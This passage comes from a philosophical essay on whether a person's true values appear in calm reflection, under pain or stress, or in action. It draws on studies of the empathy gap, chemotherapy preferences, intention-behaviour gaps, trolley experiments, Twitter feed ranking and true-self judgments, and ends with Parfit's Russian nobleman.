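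This suggests that a neutral state can also distort a person's view. The full shopper has no craving, but her fullness still affects what she expects to want. Remembering the hot state may not help much. The Decision Lab's *The Empathy Gap* describes an experiment in which people said how much money they would want for enduring some pain. Some had sampled the pain immediately before, some a week before, and some never. Those who had just felt it asked for the most. If a week is enough to dull the memory of a brief laboratory pain, the women who answered a month after giving birth may not have remembered labour vividly either.

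The higher price isn't necessarily the right one, however. To find out, the experimenters would have to put people through the pain and ask them afterwards whether the money had been enough, and the answers would still depend on a calm person's memory of the pain.

The empathy gap concerns what people expect to feel and do, and multifoliaterose wasn't predicting that he would refuse the heart. The gap gives us reason to doubt his calm ranking only to the extent that it relied on a forecast, for example if he put strangers first because he thought dying would be easier to face than it is.

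### What patients will accept

Cancer treatment is the closest thing in this research to the transplant case, because patients have to decide how much they will endure for a small chance of living longer. In *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990) gave questionnaires to patients with cancer, a matched group of people without it, and doctors and nurses. One question was whether they would accept aggressive chemotherapy for a 1% chance of cure. Of the patients, 53% said yes, compared with 19% of the matched group, 20% of oncologists, 13.5% of cancer nurses and 12.5% of general practitioners.

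Slevin and colleagues' results fit the LessWrong reader's suspicion that a sick person would find reasons to change his mind. Healthy people who say they would refuse a gruelling treatment seem, as a group, to be poor guides to what sick people want. But the researchers compared different people rather than following the same people into illness, so they didn't observe anyone changing their mind. The patients also faced a different question in practice, because a healthy man gives up nothing by turning down a 1% chance, while a patient may be giving up his only chance. Fear may be distorting the patient's judgement, or he may be judging soberly what the chance is now worth to him.

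Most later studies had similar results. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* reports that 24% of patients would accept a treatment with side effects for a 1% chance of longer survival, compared with 10% of healthy people and 7% of physicians. According to *Patients' perspectives on palliative chemotherapy of colorectal and non-colorectal cancer*, the few earlier studies mainly found that patients would accept toxic treatment for smaller gains than healthy people would.

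A survey of German melanoma patients found the reverse. In *The outweigh of toxicity versus risk of recurrence for adjuvant interferon therapy*, 130 patients and 108 physicians gave the lowest chance of being free of melanoma after five years that would make interferon worth mild to moderate side effects. Patients required about 60% on average, and physicians 42%. Doctors use adjuvant treatment after the main treatment to lower the risk that a cancer will return, so these patients were probably not choosing between the drug and an early death. If illness simply made people accept any treatment, the patients should have accepted a lower chance than the physicians. What a patient stands to lose by refusing seems to matter a great deal, which suggests that a changed situation explains at least some of Slevin's result.

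Some patients' answers are hard to explain as weighing benefits against harms. In *Patients' preferences for adjuvant chemotherapy in early-stage breast cancer*, almost 40% of the women undergoing chemotherapy said they would accept it even if it had no clinical benefit, compared with only 8% of patients who were not eligible for it. The researchers asked after the treatment decision, when doctors had probably recommended chemotherapy more strongly to the first group. A woman halfway through treatment may also not want to think that it is useless. Her answer may reflect her trust in her doctor, or her need to believe that she chose well, more than how much sickness she would endure for no benefit.

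Patients' willingness to accept severe side effects can also fall. In *Patient and Clinician Perspectives on Clinically-Meaningful Outcomes in Advanced Pancreatic Cancer*, patients gave the smallest gain in survival that would matter to them and said which side effects they would tolerate for it. At first, 70% would have accepted severe side effects for twice that gain, but at the next questionnaire only 43% would. Perhaps some had learned what the side effects were like and others were too tired to go on. The patients were at least as ill as before, so it is hard to see their earlier willingness as simply what serious illness brings out in people.

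### How much authority does the sufferer have?

None of these surveys can refute the argument that we should trust people in agony because they know exactly how bad the pain is. A calm person knows about extreme pain mostly from descriptions and faded memories, so if she decides that it is worth enduring, she may be failing to imagine it.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, describes the effect of imagining pain vividly in *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?* When he pictures someone burning alive, his mind fills with the feeling that "this is horrible and must stop." He then thinks that no happiness could outweigh it, or at least that it would take billions of years of happiness to outweigh a minute of it. He thinks most people share this reaction, but less strongly. If just imagining such pain can have this effect, people who reflect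 on torture in a comfortable room may be leaving out most of what matters about it. Schelling admitted something similar when he stopped trying to weigh Ahab's pain for fear of giving in to it.

Tomasik's reply to his critics weakens the argument. They told him he would care more about extreme happiness if he had ever felt it. He agreed that he probably would, but asked why that should count, since feeling an intense urge to make paperclips might also leave him with some lasting interest in paperclips. An experience can give us information, but it can also change our motives directly. Tomasik welcomes better facts and would refuse a pill that turned a pacifist into a murderer. He places most new experiences between the two.

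The same doubt applies to torture. Tomasik thinks the defining feature of suffering is the motivation to end one's present state of mind. On that account, when a man under torture insists that it must stop, his insistence is part of his suffering. It is evidence of how bad the torture is and a strong reason to help him, but it isn't a separate judgement he reached by comparing the torture with everything else he cares about.

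Loewenstein's theory gives a reason to doubt that he could make such a comparison. In an intense visceral state, people pay little attention to their own past and future feelings or to anyone else's. Pain works as an alarm, and it would be less useful if people could still think freely about next year. In *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice*, researchers applied painful heat to people's forearms while they made choices about money. The pain made them more inclined to take a smaller sum immediately over a larger one later, even though the money could not stop the heat.

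Attention also affects the pain. Read and Loewenstein (1999) describe experiments by Howard Leventhal and his colleagues in which people put their fingers in ice-cold water. Those who concentrated on the sensation reported less distress than those who concentrated on something else. So even a sufferer's report of her pain depends partly on where her attention is. Her distress is real, but she might have felt less of it in the same water if she had directed her attention differently.

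It seems fair to trust a person in pain about the pain but to be much more cautious about her comparisons. When she says that nothing could be worse than this, a doctor should accept that she knows what the pain is like, but need not assume that she has considered what the alternatives would be like.

### Does danger make people selfish?

The critic on LessWrong thought multifoliaterose was more selfish than he realised. If danger strips away people's professed ideals, we would expect them to treat others worse under stress.

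Experimenters usually create stress by having people speak in front of unfriendly judges, do sums aloud or hold a hand in icy water. The participants then play games with real money, in which they can share with, trust or punish one another. Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm pooled the results of these studies in a 2022 meta-analysis and found no clear overall shift towards generosity or selfishness. Stress had made people more generous in some experiments and less generous in others.

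In these games it takes no effort to be generous. Forbes and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment, published in 2024 as *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*. Healthy men, about half of them under stress, decided whether to squeeze a handle to earn money for themselves or for another person. When the effort required was low, the stressed men favoured themselves over the other person more than the unstressed men did. The effect was stronger among men who were more selfish to begin with. This may lend a little support to the view that stress reveals values, since stress seems to have widened a difference that was already there. But if a man makes less effort for a stranger after a quarter of an hour of stress, that doesn't show that he never cared about strangers.

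The stakes are far higher in a shipwreck. Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010) compared the *Titanic*, which took two hours and forty minutes to sink in 1912, with the *Lusitania*, which sank in about eighteen minutes after a torpedo hit it in 1915. On the *Titanic*, about 70% of the women survived but only about 20% of the men, and children also did better than adult men. On the *Lusitania*, women had no such advantage, and young adults of both sexes were the most likely to survive. Frey and his colleagues concluded that people acted on the instinct to save themselves when they had only minutes, and went back to following social norms when they had more time. Hanson used this contrast to illustrate near and far thinking.

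Elinder and Erixson (2012) tested the idea on 18 shipwrecks from 1852 to 2011, with more than 15,000 people on board. Overall, women were less likely to survive than men, and crew were more likely to survive than passengers. Elinder and Erixson summed up behavior in such disasters as "every man for himself." How long a ship took to sink made no apparent difference to how women fared, so two ships were too few to support the theory about time. Women did better when the captain ordered that they go first.

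Their figures show who lived, so we have to guess what people chose. On a ship that is sinking fast, people who can swim, climb a sloping deck and hold on to wreckage are more likely to survive, even if nobody pushes anyone aside. Long skirts would have made all of that harder, and the crew had the advantage of knowing where the boats were. The deaths of so many men on the *Titanic* don't prove that they were unselfish either, because officers kept men away from some of the lifeboats. The records don't distinguish a man who gave up his seat to a stranger from one whom an officer turned away.

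Perhaps the most useful finding is that the captain's orders evidently changed how people behaved, at least on some ships. If danger exposed people's true selves, those orders shouldn't have made much difference. Either people's conduct in an emergency depends heavily on what those in charge demand, or those in charge can stop people from acting on what they most want. In both cases, we have little reason to treat behavior in an emergency as revealing a person's true values.

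### The bargain under torture

In multifoliaterose's bargain, a man gets a short rest now in exchange for 50 more years of torture later. No one could ethically offer it, but we can still say what would count as evidence.

The rest itself would provide some evidence. While it lasts, the man is out of pain, and he knows more about torture than any calm person who has only read about it. If he wants to take back his acceptance within an hour of the pain stopping, that supports the view that torture distorted his choice. Because he knows what torture is like, his regret would count for more than the regret of someone who had never suffered. If he says instead that the rest was worth it and that he would agree again, the case that torture revealed his values would be much stronger. But we would first have to make sure that he understood what 50 years meant and wasn't just dreading a return to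 the room.

Suppose the 50 years begin. The man is again in the condition in which he accepted the bargain, so if values vary with circumstances, and his values under torture favoured it, he should still approve. He might, but it seems more likely that he would curse the bargain every day and yet, on any of those days, accept another like it. In that case, he does not endorse the trade even under torture. He wants immediate relief each time, and rejects the bargain once he has to suffer its consequences.

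We could also ask him, while he is in pain, whether the prisoner in the next cell should take the same bargain. If he says yes, he may have come to think that a short rest is worth 50 years, which would support the view that his values are different under torture. If he says the other man would be mad to take it, he still has the judgement he had before, and the pain is keeping him from acting on it in his own case.

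Tomasik's argument about the badness of torture doesn't support the man's decision to accept the bargain. If calm people underrate how terrible torture is, then they underrate the 50 years as well as the present pain, and the bargain is even worse than it looks to them. The argument would support giving in if he had to choose between his pain and something quite different, such as the life of a friend whose name the torturers want.

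## How far words and deeds diverge, and which people call true

Most people have said they would do something and then not done it. Suppose a man tells a colleague that he would give £50 to a food bank, but gives nothing when a collector knocks on his door. He may have said it only to sound generous, or he may have meant it and misjudged how he would feel about giving up the money. If he thinks at the door that he ought to give and still doesn't, his will was weak. Or his colleague may have asked a poor question, about food banks in general, and the collector may have come in the week the rent was due.

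If the man was insincere, he never cared about the food bank the way he claimed to. Under any of the other explanations, he may care about it. We can therefore infer little about his values from the size of the gap between his words and deeds until we know what caused it.

### Good intentions

Psychologists have closely studied the gap between intentions and behaviour. Intentions are narrower than values. For example, a woman who values her health may intend to swim on Tuesdays. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, estimate that people act on their intentions about half the time. Across 422 studies, the average correlation between intentions and later behaviour was 0.53, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Intentions therefore account for a little over a quarter of the variation in people's behaviour.

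Even that may exaggerate how much intentions affect behaviour, because people who intend to swim often have the habit already. Experiments avoid this problem by changing people's intentions and measuring what they then do. In these experiments, a medium-to-large change in intentions shifted behaviour by only 0.36 of a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. Jekauc and colleagues (2025) still call the gap between intentions and behaviour a significant and persistent challenge for health psychology.

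Most of the gap comes from people who intend to act and don't, rather than from people who act without intending to. Some people probably exaggerate their good intentions to please whoever is asking, since intentions predict behaviour less well when they rest on social pressure than when they rest on the person's own beliefs. But many failures have more ordinary causes, such as forgetting. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young people forgot to do what they intended after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when they also had something else to attend to.

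The success of if-then plans is also evidence against insincerity as the main reason people fail to do what they say they intend. In an if-then plan, a person decides in advance when and how to act, for example "If I have finished breakfast, then I will take my pill." Across 94 studies, people who made such plans did 0.65 SD better than people who only had the intention. Making a plan doesn't give people a new reason to care about their goals, so the plans probably wouldn't have helped so much if most of those who failed had never cared.

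People also fail to do what they intend because they lack the means. Intentions predict behaviour better for some social and economic groups than for others, and Sheeran and Webb connect this with the resources an act requires. A cleaner with two jobs who never gets to the pool may value her health as much as a neighbour who swims daily.

Weakness of will is harder to separate from not caring. People torn between what they want and what they think they should do sometimes find excuses for giving in, and Sheeran and Webb conclude that people can willingly undermine their own intentions. A smoker who tells herself she has earned a cigarette hasn't forgotten anything. Caplan would say she prefers to smoke, but she wouldn't need an excuse if she no longer cared about her health.

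The best sign that people will carry out an intention is that they report the same one each time they are asked. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks values last, because it gives repeated statements more weight than a single remark. But telling other people about an intention can make someone less likely to act on it. When the intention helps her be a certain kind of person, and others notice it, she may feel that she is already that person. If announcing his refusal made multifoliaterose feel like an altruist, he might have done better to keep it to himself.

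### Money against another person's pain

Forgetting can't explain a choice that people make on the spot. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend it over 20 rounds to protect a stranger from electric shocks. Paying £1 in a round stopped the shock, paying less weakened it, and paying nothing let the strongest shock through. The researchers promised to multiply whatever was left by up to ten, so a participant could take home as much as £200. Each participant met the stranger beforehand, felt a mild sample shock, and watched the stranger's hand react on a video feed. The stranger was working for the researchers, and the video was a recording.

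Another 26 people only read a short description and imagined what they would do. They imagined keeping £1.53 on average, while the people with real money kept £12.52. Of 88 others asked to predict the outcome, 74% expected people to keep less money when the shocks were real.

This is weaker support than it looks for the critic who thought multifoliaterose was more selfish than he believed, because the people who only read the description answered a cruder question. They could say only that they would spend their £20 to prevent all the shocks or that they would keep it and let the other person suffer, so someone willing to give up about £8 had no way to say so. Their average is about what we would get if two of the 26 kept everything and the rest kept nothing. The people in the laboratory could give up 40p in one round and 20p in the next, and they gave up £7.48 on average.

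FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three fuller versions with imaginary money. One group read a longer description, and another worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. A third group of 15 did nearly everything the original participants had done, including meeting the stranger and feeling the sample shock, but knew that the money and shocks were imaginary. People kept more money in each fuller version, and the third group kept about as much as the people with real money.

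A wish to look kind doesn't explain the readers' answers well, because the people who had just met the stranger had more reason to look kind and still admitted that they would keep most of the money. Strong feelings in the moment don't explain the results well either. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, a 2014 comparison of real and imagined dilemmas, suggests that a real dilemma may stir up feelings that people don't foresee when they imagine it calmly, but the third group had no cash to tempt them and saw nobody in pain.

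FeldmanHall and colleagues think that a bare description leaves people to imagine the rest, so they fall back on a familiar principle such as not hurting others. If they are right, the readers' answers reflect both failed prediction and a badly posed question. A sceptic could object that people have little reason to be kind when both the money and the shocks are imaginary, so the third group may have matched the original participants for different reasons.

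The original participants weren't simply selfish, either. They gave up more than a third of their money to reduce the shocks to someone they had just met, even though each pound they kept might have become ten. A woman who spent £7 and let a weakened shock through in most rounds cared about both the money and the stranger, so neither "I would never hurt someone for money" nor "she only cares about money" describes her well.

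### Shocks for mice

In FeldmanHall's experiment, people behaved worse than the readers expected of themselves. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) also found a gap between words and deeds, but it is hard to say which were better. They adapted the trolley problem, in which a person must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one bystander instead of several. Each of 192 students entered a room with two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The researchers didn't shock any mice, though the students didn't know this.

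Of these students, 16% let the five mice be shocked, while 34% of the 83 students who read about the same situation said they would. Nobody stood to gain by pressing the button or leaving it alone, so temptation can't explain the difference.

Both groups had earlier rated how appropriate it was to harm one person to save several in ten imaginary dilemmas. These ratings predicted what the readers said they would do about the mice, but not what the students in the laboratory did. However, the laboratory students who had rated such sacrifices as more appropriate doubted their decision less and were less uncomfortable with it. On Sripada's view, caring about something involves more than acting for it, so the ratings may have reflected something about these students' values even though they didn't predict what the students did.

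There was also little variation in behaviour for the ratings to predict, because five out of six students pressed the button. And the researchers had asked whether it was appropriate to sacrifice people, not whether the students would give a mouse a shock. On average, the students leaned slightly towards believing that no shock would come, although leaving out the most sceptical didn't change the results. Plunkett and Greene (2019) questioned the mouse findings, but agreed that studying hypothetical decisions can't replace studying real ones.

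Bostyn noticed afterwards that students who had pressed the button often seemed apologetic. In Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018), he suggests that people may give the most socially acceptable answer to a hypothetical question because they don't have to live with the result. This resembles Hanson's idea that people use noble opinions to impress others. But an experimenter stayed in the room while the laboratory students decided, so they had at least as much reason to worry about how they looked as people answering the hypothetical question. Bostyn and colleagues' other suggestion, that people misjudge situations they have never been in, seems more likely.

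In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes a later study in which he and his colleagues used human volunteers. Participants could let two volunteers receive a painful shock, or walk up to a third, look that person in the eye and press a button on their shoulder to redirect the shock to them. This time, participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict their choices, but only modestly.

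The participants then watched the volunteers receive the shock and faced the same choice again. According to *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, about a third of them switched, mostly to share out the pain. Bostyn says that a participant's first choice did not help predict the second. So a real choice, made a few minutes earlier in the same room, could predict behaviour as poorly as an answer on a questionnaire. A participant who switched could explain that he had wanted to be fair both times, whereas an observer who saw only his choices might have inferred that he first wanted as few people as possible to suffer and then changed his mind.

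Other explanations were less expected, such as one participant's view that the pair would suffer less because they had each other. Researchers commonly classify doing nothing in these dilemmas as deontological (following a rule such as never harming an innocent person) and acting as utilitarian (aiming for the best overall result). *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique from 2025, criticizes this practice. The participant who left the pair to be shocked because they had company was judging who would suffer most, not following a rule against harm. We know this only because he explained his choice to the researchers.

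### What people want to see on Twitter

Social media companies infer what huge numbers of people want. In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting user actions such as replying, reposting or lingering for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 participants, they mixed the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

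Overall, people liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the most recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets were angrier and more hostile to the other political side. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer, so by that measure they preferred it.

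Weakness of will may explain part of this, as when someone argues with a stranger late at night and regrets it the next morning. But the time people spend on a tweet is a poor measure of whether they want to see it. People read a letter from the tax office more carefully than a postcard, without wanting more such letters. A company that treats attention as preference is using a bad method to learn what people want, just as FeldmanHall's short description was a bad way to question its readers.

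Insincerity seems a poor explanation, because what users said they wanted wasn't especially noble. When Milli and colleagues selected the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, anger and hostility fell. But hostility fell almost entirely because attacks on the user's own side were removed, while attacks on opponents remained about as common as before. These lists also contained fewer tweets from opponents. People trying to impress the researchers would more likely have said they wanted to hear from everyone. Hanson's theory also predicts nobler requests than these.

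The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and half of those came from the algorithm. Users might have welcomed polite opponents if there had been more of them. Users often had no preference between several tweets, and when the researchers broke these ties by choosing the less hostile tweet, they reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more tweets from their own side.

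In 2026, Northwestern University described an experiment that compared three feeds: one ranked to maximise engagement, one with the newest posts first, and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to the people who post most. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed the participants every week. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic posts, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before. If people had really wanted the toxic posts, they should have missed them. But enjoyment is again self-reported, so an economist who trusts only choices would look instead at how long people stayed on the platform.

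### The preacher and his desires

Few gaps between people's words and deeds have an obvious explanation, so others usually explain them with an opinion about what the person is really like. The philosopher Joshua Knobe studied how people form these opinions using the real case of Mark Pierpont, an evangelical preacher who encouraged gay people to seek a "cure". Pierpont was gay himself and constantly fought desires he thought sinful. Knobe discussed him in a 2011 newspaper column, which a doctoral student examined on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics.

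According to Knobe, the public tends to say that Pierpont's desires showed who he really was, and that being true to himself would have meant accepting them. Most philosophers define the true self by what a person values and endorses, and by that standard Pierpont was true to himself when he resisted. The popular answer isn't based on his choices, which were to preach and to resist his desires. Someone who judged him only by his conduct might well agree with the philosophers.

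Knobe suspected that neither account described how people decide. He thought they first judge which kind of life is worth living, and then treat the part of the person drawn to that life as the **true self**, meaning who the person really is. To test this, he gave liberals and conservatives short stories about people who changed an important part of their lives, some in ways conservatives would approve of and others in ways liberals would. He then asked whether the person's true self had emerged. Each group was more inclined to say it had when the change was one that group favours.

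The writer on Practical Ethics thinks that if Knobe is right, people are using a bad test for the true self. He thinks a true self should be whatever fundamentally characterises a person, and some people are fundamentally racists or opportunists. He suggests that Pierpont's faith and his desires were both part of who he was, just as a woman can be shy and also long for company. To decide what to do, Pierpont would then have to ask which parts of himself were worth being faithful to. This is a sensible description of Pierpont, but it means that finding out who he was would not settle how he should live.

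### A true self that is always good

Strohminger, Knobe and Newman later reviewed the research on these beliefs. In an online discussion of their article, the Cognition and Culture post *Is there really no such thing as the true self?* gives an example. When a violent drunk becomes a model citizen, people credit his true self, but when a model citizen becomes a violent drunk, they blame his circumstances. Researchers have found this belief in a morally good true self in different cultures, and even among misanthropes and pessimists, so it is unlikely to be just a Western idea or a habit of cheerful people who think well of everyone.

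Strohminger, Knobe and Newman concluded that people believe in a true self but that no such thing exists. No observation could show that it does, and what people count as part of it depends too much on who is judging. If a liberal and a conservative agree on every fact about Pierpont and still disagree about who he really is, no further discovery could settle their disagreement.

The Cognition and Culture post replies that people can be wrong about a thing without being wrong that it exists. The Vikings thought Thor threw lightning, but their word still referred to lightning. In the same way, "true self" might refer to the desires whose fulfilment makes a life meaningful. A woman may want both to get rich and to create a beautiful work of art, and find that only the art makes her life feel worthwhile. Researchers could look for such desires by asking people directly, or by listening to what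 they regret when they are dying. Bronnie Ware, an Australian nurse, recorded that her dying patients commonly regretted working too much, chasing money and not spending more time with friends and family.

This reply partly succeeds, because which of a person's desires makes her life feel meaningful is a factual question. But deathbed regrets are weak evidence, because a dying man gives up nothing by wishing he had worked less, and he may be forgetting what his salary paid for. The reply also doesn't explain why the true self should always be good. The writer argues that different cultures and individuals may find meaning in much the same things that they consider virtuous, but a fanatic may find his deepest meaning in persecuting people.

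In Cognition and Culture's *To be or not to be two?*, another contributor asks whether we need a true self to explain the findings. People might simply be comparing the life they lead with the one they would like to lead, which is close to Frankfurt's idea of wanting to have better desires, or they might be too optimistic about human morality. She suggests that belief in a true self may also have a social use, because saying "this is not really who I am" protects a person's good name, whereas saying "I hope to become kinder" admits a fault.

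In *The True Self is the Person You Want Others to Believe You Are*, Henderson describes the psychologist Roy Baumeister's view that people feel authentic when they live up to the reputation they want. Someone caught doing something shameful may say "That wasn't really me" and sincerely believe it. Henderson mentions evidence that people feel more authentic when they behave in ways society admires, such as being agreeable and conscientious. In one study, people also reported feeling more authentic with others than alone, even though they were more open to outside influence in company.

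Baumeister's theory gives us a reason to be careful when people disown their own acts, but it fits less well with what they say about others. A stranger who reads about the reformed drunk has no reputation to protect but still credits the man's true self with the change. It is also awkward to use the theory to decide who Pierpont was. His standing in his church presumably depended on resisting his desires, so he may have felt most authentic in the pulpit, but many people would say he was deceiving himself there.

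### Arguments about who someone really is

Many arguments about true values start from cases where the answer seems obvious. Frankfurt's unwilling addict really wants to abstain. Ahab, who begged the sailors to keep the hot iron away, really wants to live. Huckleberry Finn really cares about Jim, whatever his conscience tells him. Defenders of calm reflection can cite the addict as support, as can people who look to conduct with Huck. But most readers approve of sobriety, survival and helping Jim, so Knobe's theory predicts all three answers without a theory of true values.

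We can test such intuitions by changing what is at stake in a case while keeping its structure. Suppose a man who grew up among racists still feels contempt for people of other races, but condemns the feeling and works to get rid of it. Like Pierpont, he didn't choose the feeling, and it conflicts with his convictions. Many people who say that Pierpont's desires were his true self would refuse to say the same of this man's contempt. They may have good reasons to treat the two men differently, since Pierpont's desires harm nobody and the other man's contempt is unjust. But those are reasons to think that Pierpont's desires are better than the contempt, not that they are a deeper part of who he is.

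The critic on LessWrong may not be an exception. He thought multifoliaterose's true self was less generous than his words, but the critic also thought it was a mistake to leave out one's own well-being, so he may not have considered that self any worse.

Arguments that don't depend on these intuitions are unaffected. Watson's objection that a second-order desire is only another desire doesn't depend on whether we approve of the addict's sobriety. DesRoches could show that Joe does worse by his own standards if he always takes the cake, whatever the reader thinks of cake. The findings also matter less when someone is judging her own desires. If the smoker says on Saturday that the craving wasn't really her, she is applying her own values, which are what a defender of calm reflection wants to know. The defender only has to make sure she isn't saying it for her sister's benefit.

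A doctor may feel certain that a patient's real self is the one who promised his money to charity, not the one now begging for a heart. She could imagine a second patient who calmly promised his money to a cause she despises and now begs to live. If she feels equally certain that his real self is the one begging, her opinion of the two causes has decided which self she calls real.

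## Can a person's true values change?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will one day inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of the man asking her as a corrupted later self. A land reformer and a landowner could agree on every fact of this story and still disagree about when the nobleman was really himself.

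Suppose he signs the document at 25 and asks her to revoke it at 50, shortly before he inherits. He is calm at both ages and has held his later view for years, so this isn't a brief change of mind like the smoker's on Friday night. But corruption is only one possible explanation for the change.

### Four ways to become a conservative

He may have discovered what he valued all along. At 25 he loved late-night talk with clever radicals and never much liked the peasants he met. When his friends moved away, he lost interest in land reform, and he now sees that he had really cared about belonging to the group.

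Or he may have corrected an error. He used to believe that peasants who owned land would prosper, but then a neighbour gave his estate away, and within ten years moneylenders owned most of it. He still values the peasants' welfare, and his preference about the land has changed only because he now thinks a well-run estate would help them more.

A third possibility is that he acquired a new value. He came to care about handing something on by raising his children on his father's estate and planting an orchard there for his grandchildren. He did not care about this at 25, and learning some fact he had overlooked would not have made him care.

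Finally, he may have lost a value through pressure or damage. The police arrested his friends and questioned him for months, and he learned not to think about politics. A stroke could have had a similar effect by leaving him indifferent to people he used to worry about.

He makes the same request in all four cases, so his wife would have to look at more than the request. If he had cared only about belonging, he would probably have neglected the villagers at 25 whenever no friend was watching. If the moneylenders changed his mind, she could show him a district where small farmers are flourishing. He would then want to sign again if he had only corrected an error, but if he immediately thought of another objection, he must have had some other reason.

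A man who has acquired a new value can usually say what he sees in it, and will have given something up for it. One who has lost a value through fear may have no explanation, or may think of one only when asked, and his old concern may return once he is safe abroad. If a stroke changed his values, the brain damage may never heal, so his wife would have to rely on what doctors could tell her about the stroke.

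None of these tests is conclusive. Only the older man can report what he felt at 25, and he may remember it in a way that suits his present views. He also stands to gain an estate. The explanations can also overlap. His love of the orchard may have made him quicker to believe the story about the moneylenders.

A person's true values change only if the person gains or loses a value, not if they discover one they already had or correct an error. Anyone who thinks true values never change therefore has to explain every apparent gain as a discovery or a correction, and every apparent loss as a value that is still there but hidden.

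### What a person cannot help caring about

Harry Frankfurt, who also proposed the hierarchy of desires, gives some support to the view that true values are stable. He noticed that a person may decide she has overwhelming reason to leave someone she loves, and then find that she can't bring herself to do it. Frankfurt called this **volitional necessity**. It differs from addiction because she doesn't regard what stops her as an alien force or want to be free of it. Frankfurt thought that such limits on the will make up a person's essential nature, so someone who betrays what he loves also betrays himself (Kristinsson, 2007, *Authenticity, Identity, and Fidelity to Self*).

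The young nobleman talks about his ideals in much the same way. But he is afraid that he will stop being a socialist, not that he will keep the land while he still is one. Volitional necessity doesn't protect him from that change, because a man who can't give up a concern by deciding to may still lose it slowly over 25 years.

Kristinsson raises two further difficulties. First, whether a person can get rid of a characteristic is a separate question from whether she would be the same person without it. Someone may never overcome her fear of dogs, but she would still be herself if she did. Second, Frankfurt says that a person's essential concerns effectively determine what she wills. If they always do, nobody can act against them, so self-betrayal is impossible. The philosopher David Velleman suspects that people believe in such essences because they would like to have one.

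In later lectures, Frankfurt put more emphasis on the effort of caring. Someone who cares about something wants to go on wanting it, and will try to revive the desire if it starts to fade. The nobleman's document fits this description well, since he is trying to make sure that his ideals outlast his enthusiasm. But if caring takes this kind of effort, a person can also stop caring.

In *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously*, Golden questions whether people should try so hard to stay the same. Frankfurt's ideal is a person without inner conflict, which makes ambivalence look like a defect. Golden prefers an ideal of humility, in which people accept that the self is multiple and precarious, and treat loss and transformation as valuable chances to learn. This ideal suits a nobleman who changed his mind by arguing with peasants and neighbours. It is less helpful to one whom the police frightened out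 of his beliefs, because that change is also a transformation.

### Learning to care

The philosopher Agnes Callard argued in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can acquire new values rationally and through their own efforts. The difficulty is that a student who doesn't yet love classical music seems to have no reason to learn to love it. Callard answers that the student does have a reason, but one she knows is inadequate. She may go to concerts partly to please a friend, and have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake, but she also senses that the music has a value she can't yet appreciate. She hopes to replace her present reason with a better one.

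The nobleman may have become a socialist in this way. Suppose he was a spoilt cadet at 18 who visited the villages because he admired a friend who did. He was embarrassed by this reason, and kept visiting until he cared about the people there for their own sake. He had no old love of peasants to discover, and he wasn't correcting a mistake about farming.

Callard's account also distinguishes two ways he might have become a conservative. If he worked at understanding why his father cared about the estate, he was aspiring to a new value. If he simply got used to eating well, he drifted. He might still end up with a real value that way, but he couldn't claim to have had a reason for moving towards it.

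A person trying to acquire new values will often fail to live up to them. In *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, White (2023) considers how to understand Samantha, who resolves to stop apologizing needlessly, does it again, and says, "That's not who I am." White distinguishes how a person thinks of herself from how the world looks to her as she acts. Samantha now thinks of herself as someone who stands her ground, but a tense conversation still seems to her to call for an apology. White calls what remains of her old outlook a residual practical identity.

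White compares four versions of a father who agrees to stay late at the office on the night of a family event. The first sincerely believes he balances work and home well, and doesn't notice how much his work dominates what he sees. The second knows he works too much but has decided that this is just the way he is. The third, the aspirant, has started to change and feels the pull of both his family and the office. The fourth, the denier, half suspects that his friends are right to call him a workaholic but insists that he isn't one. The aspirant and the denier might use the same words about who they really are, but the aspirant says them to strengthen his commitment to change, while the denier is trying to avoid changing.

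So we can assess the excuse "That wasn't really me" by asking whether the person admits that the tendency is also hers and whether she is doing anything about it, which is a better test than whether we like her better side. White thinks Samantha can sincerely say that she isn't that person, but would be more honest to add that she partly still is. Similarly, if the nobleman at 25 shouts at his coachman and is ashamed of it, his shame is a reason to think he has begun to become a socialist, though it doesn't show that he has finished.

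### Mistaken, corrupted or someone else?

The young nobleman asks his wife to treat the older man as someone else. Parfit took this way of talking seriously because he thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, which comes in degrees. The man at 50 may be only weakly connected to the man at 25. Parfit imagined that the wife might feel that she had made her promise to the young man and that the older man couldn't release her from it.

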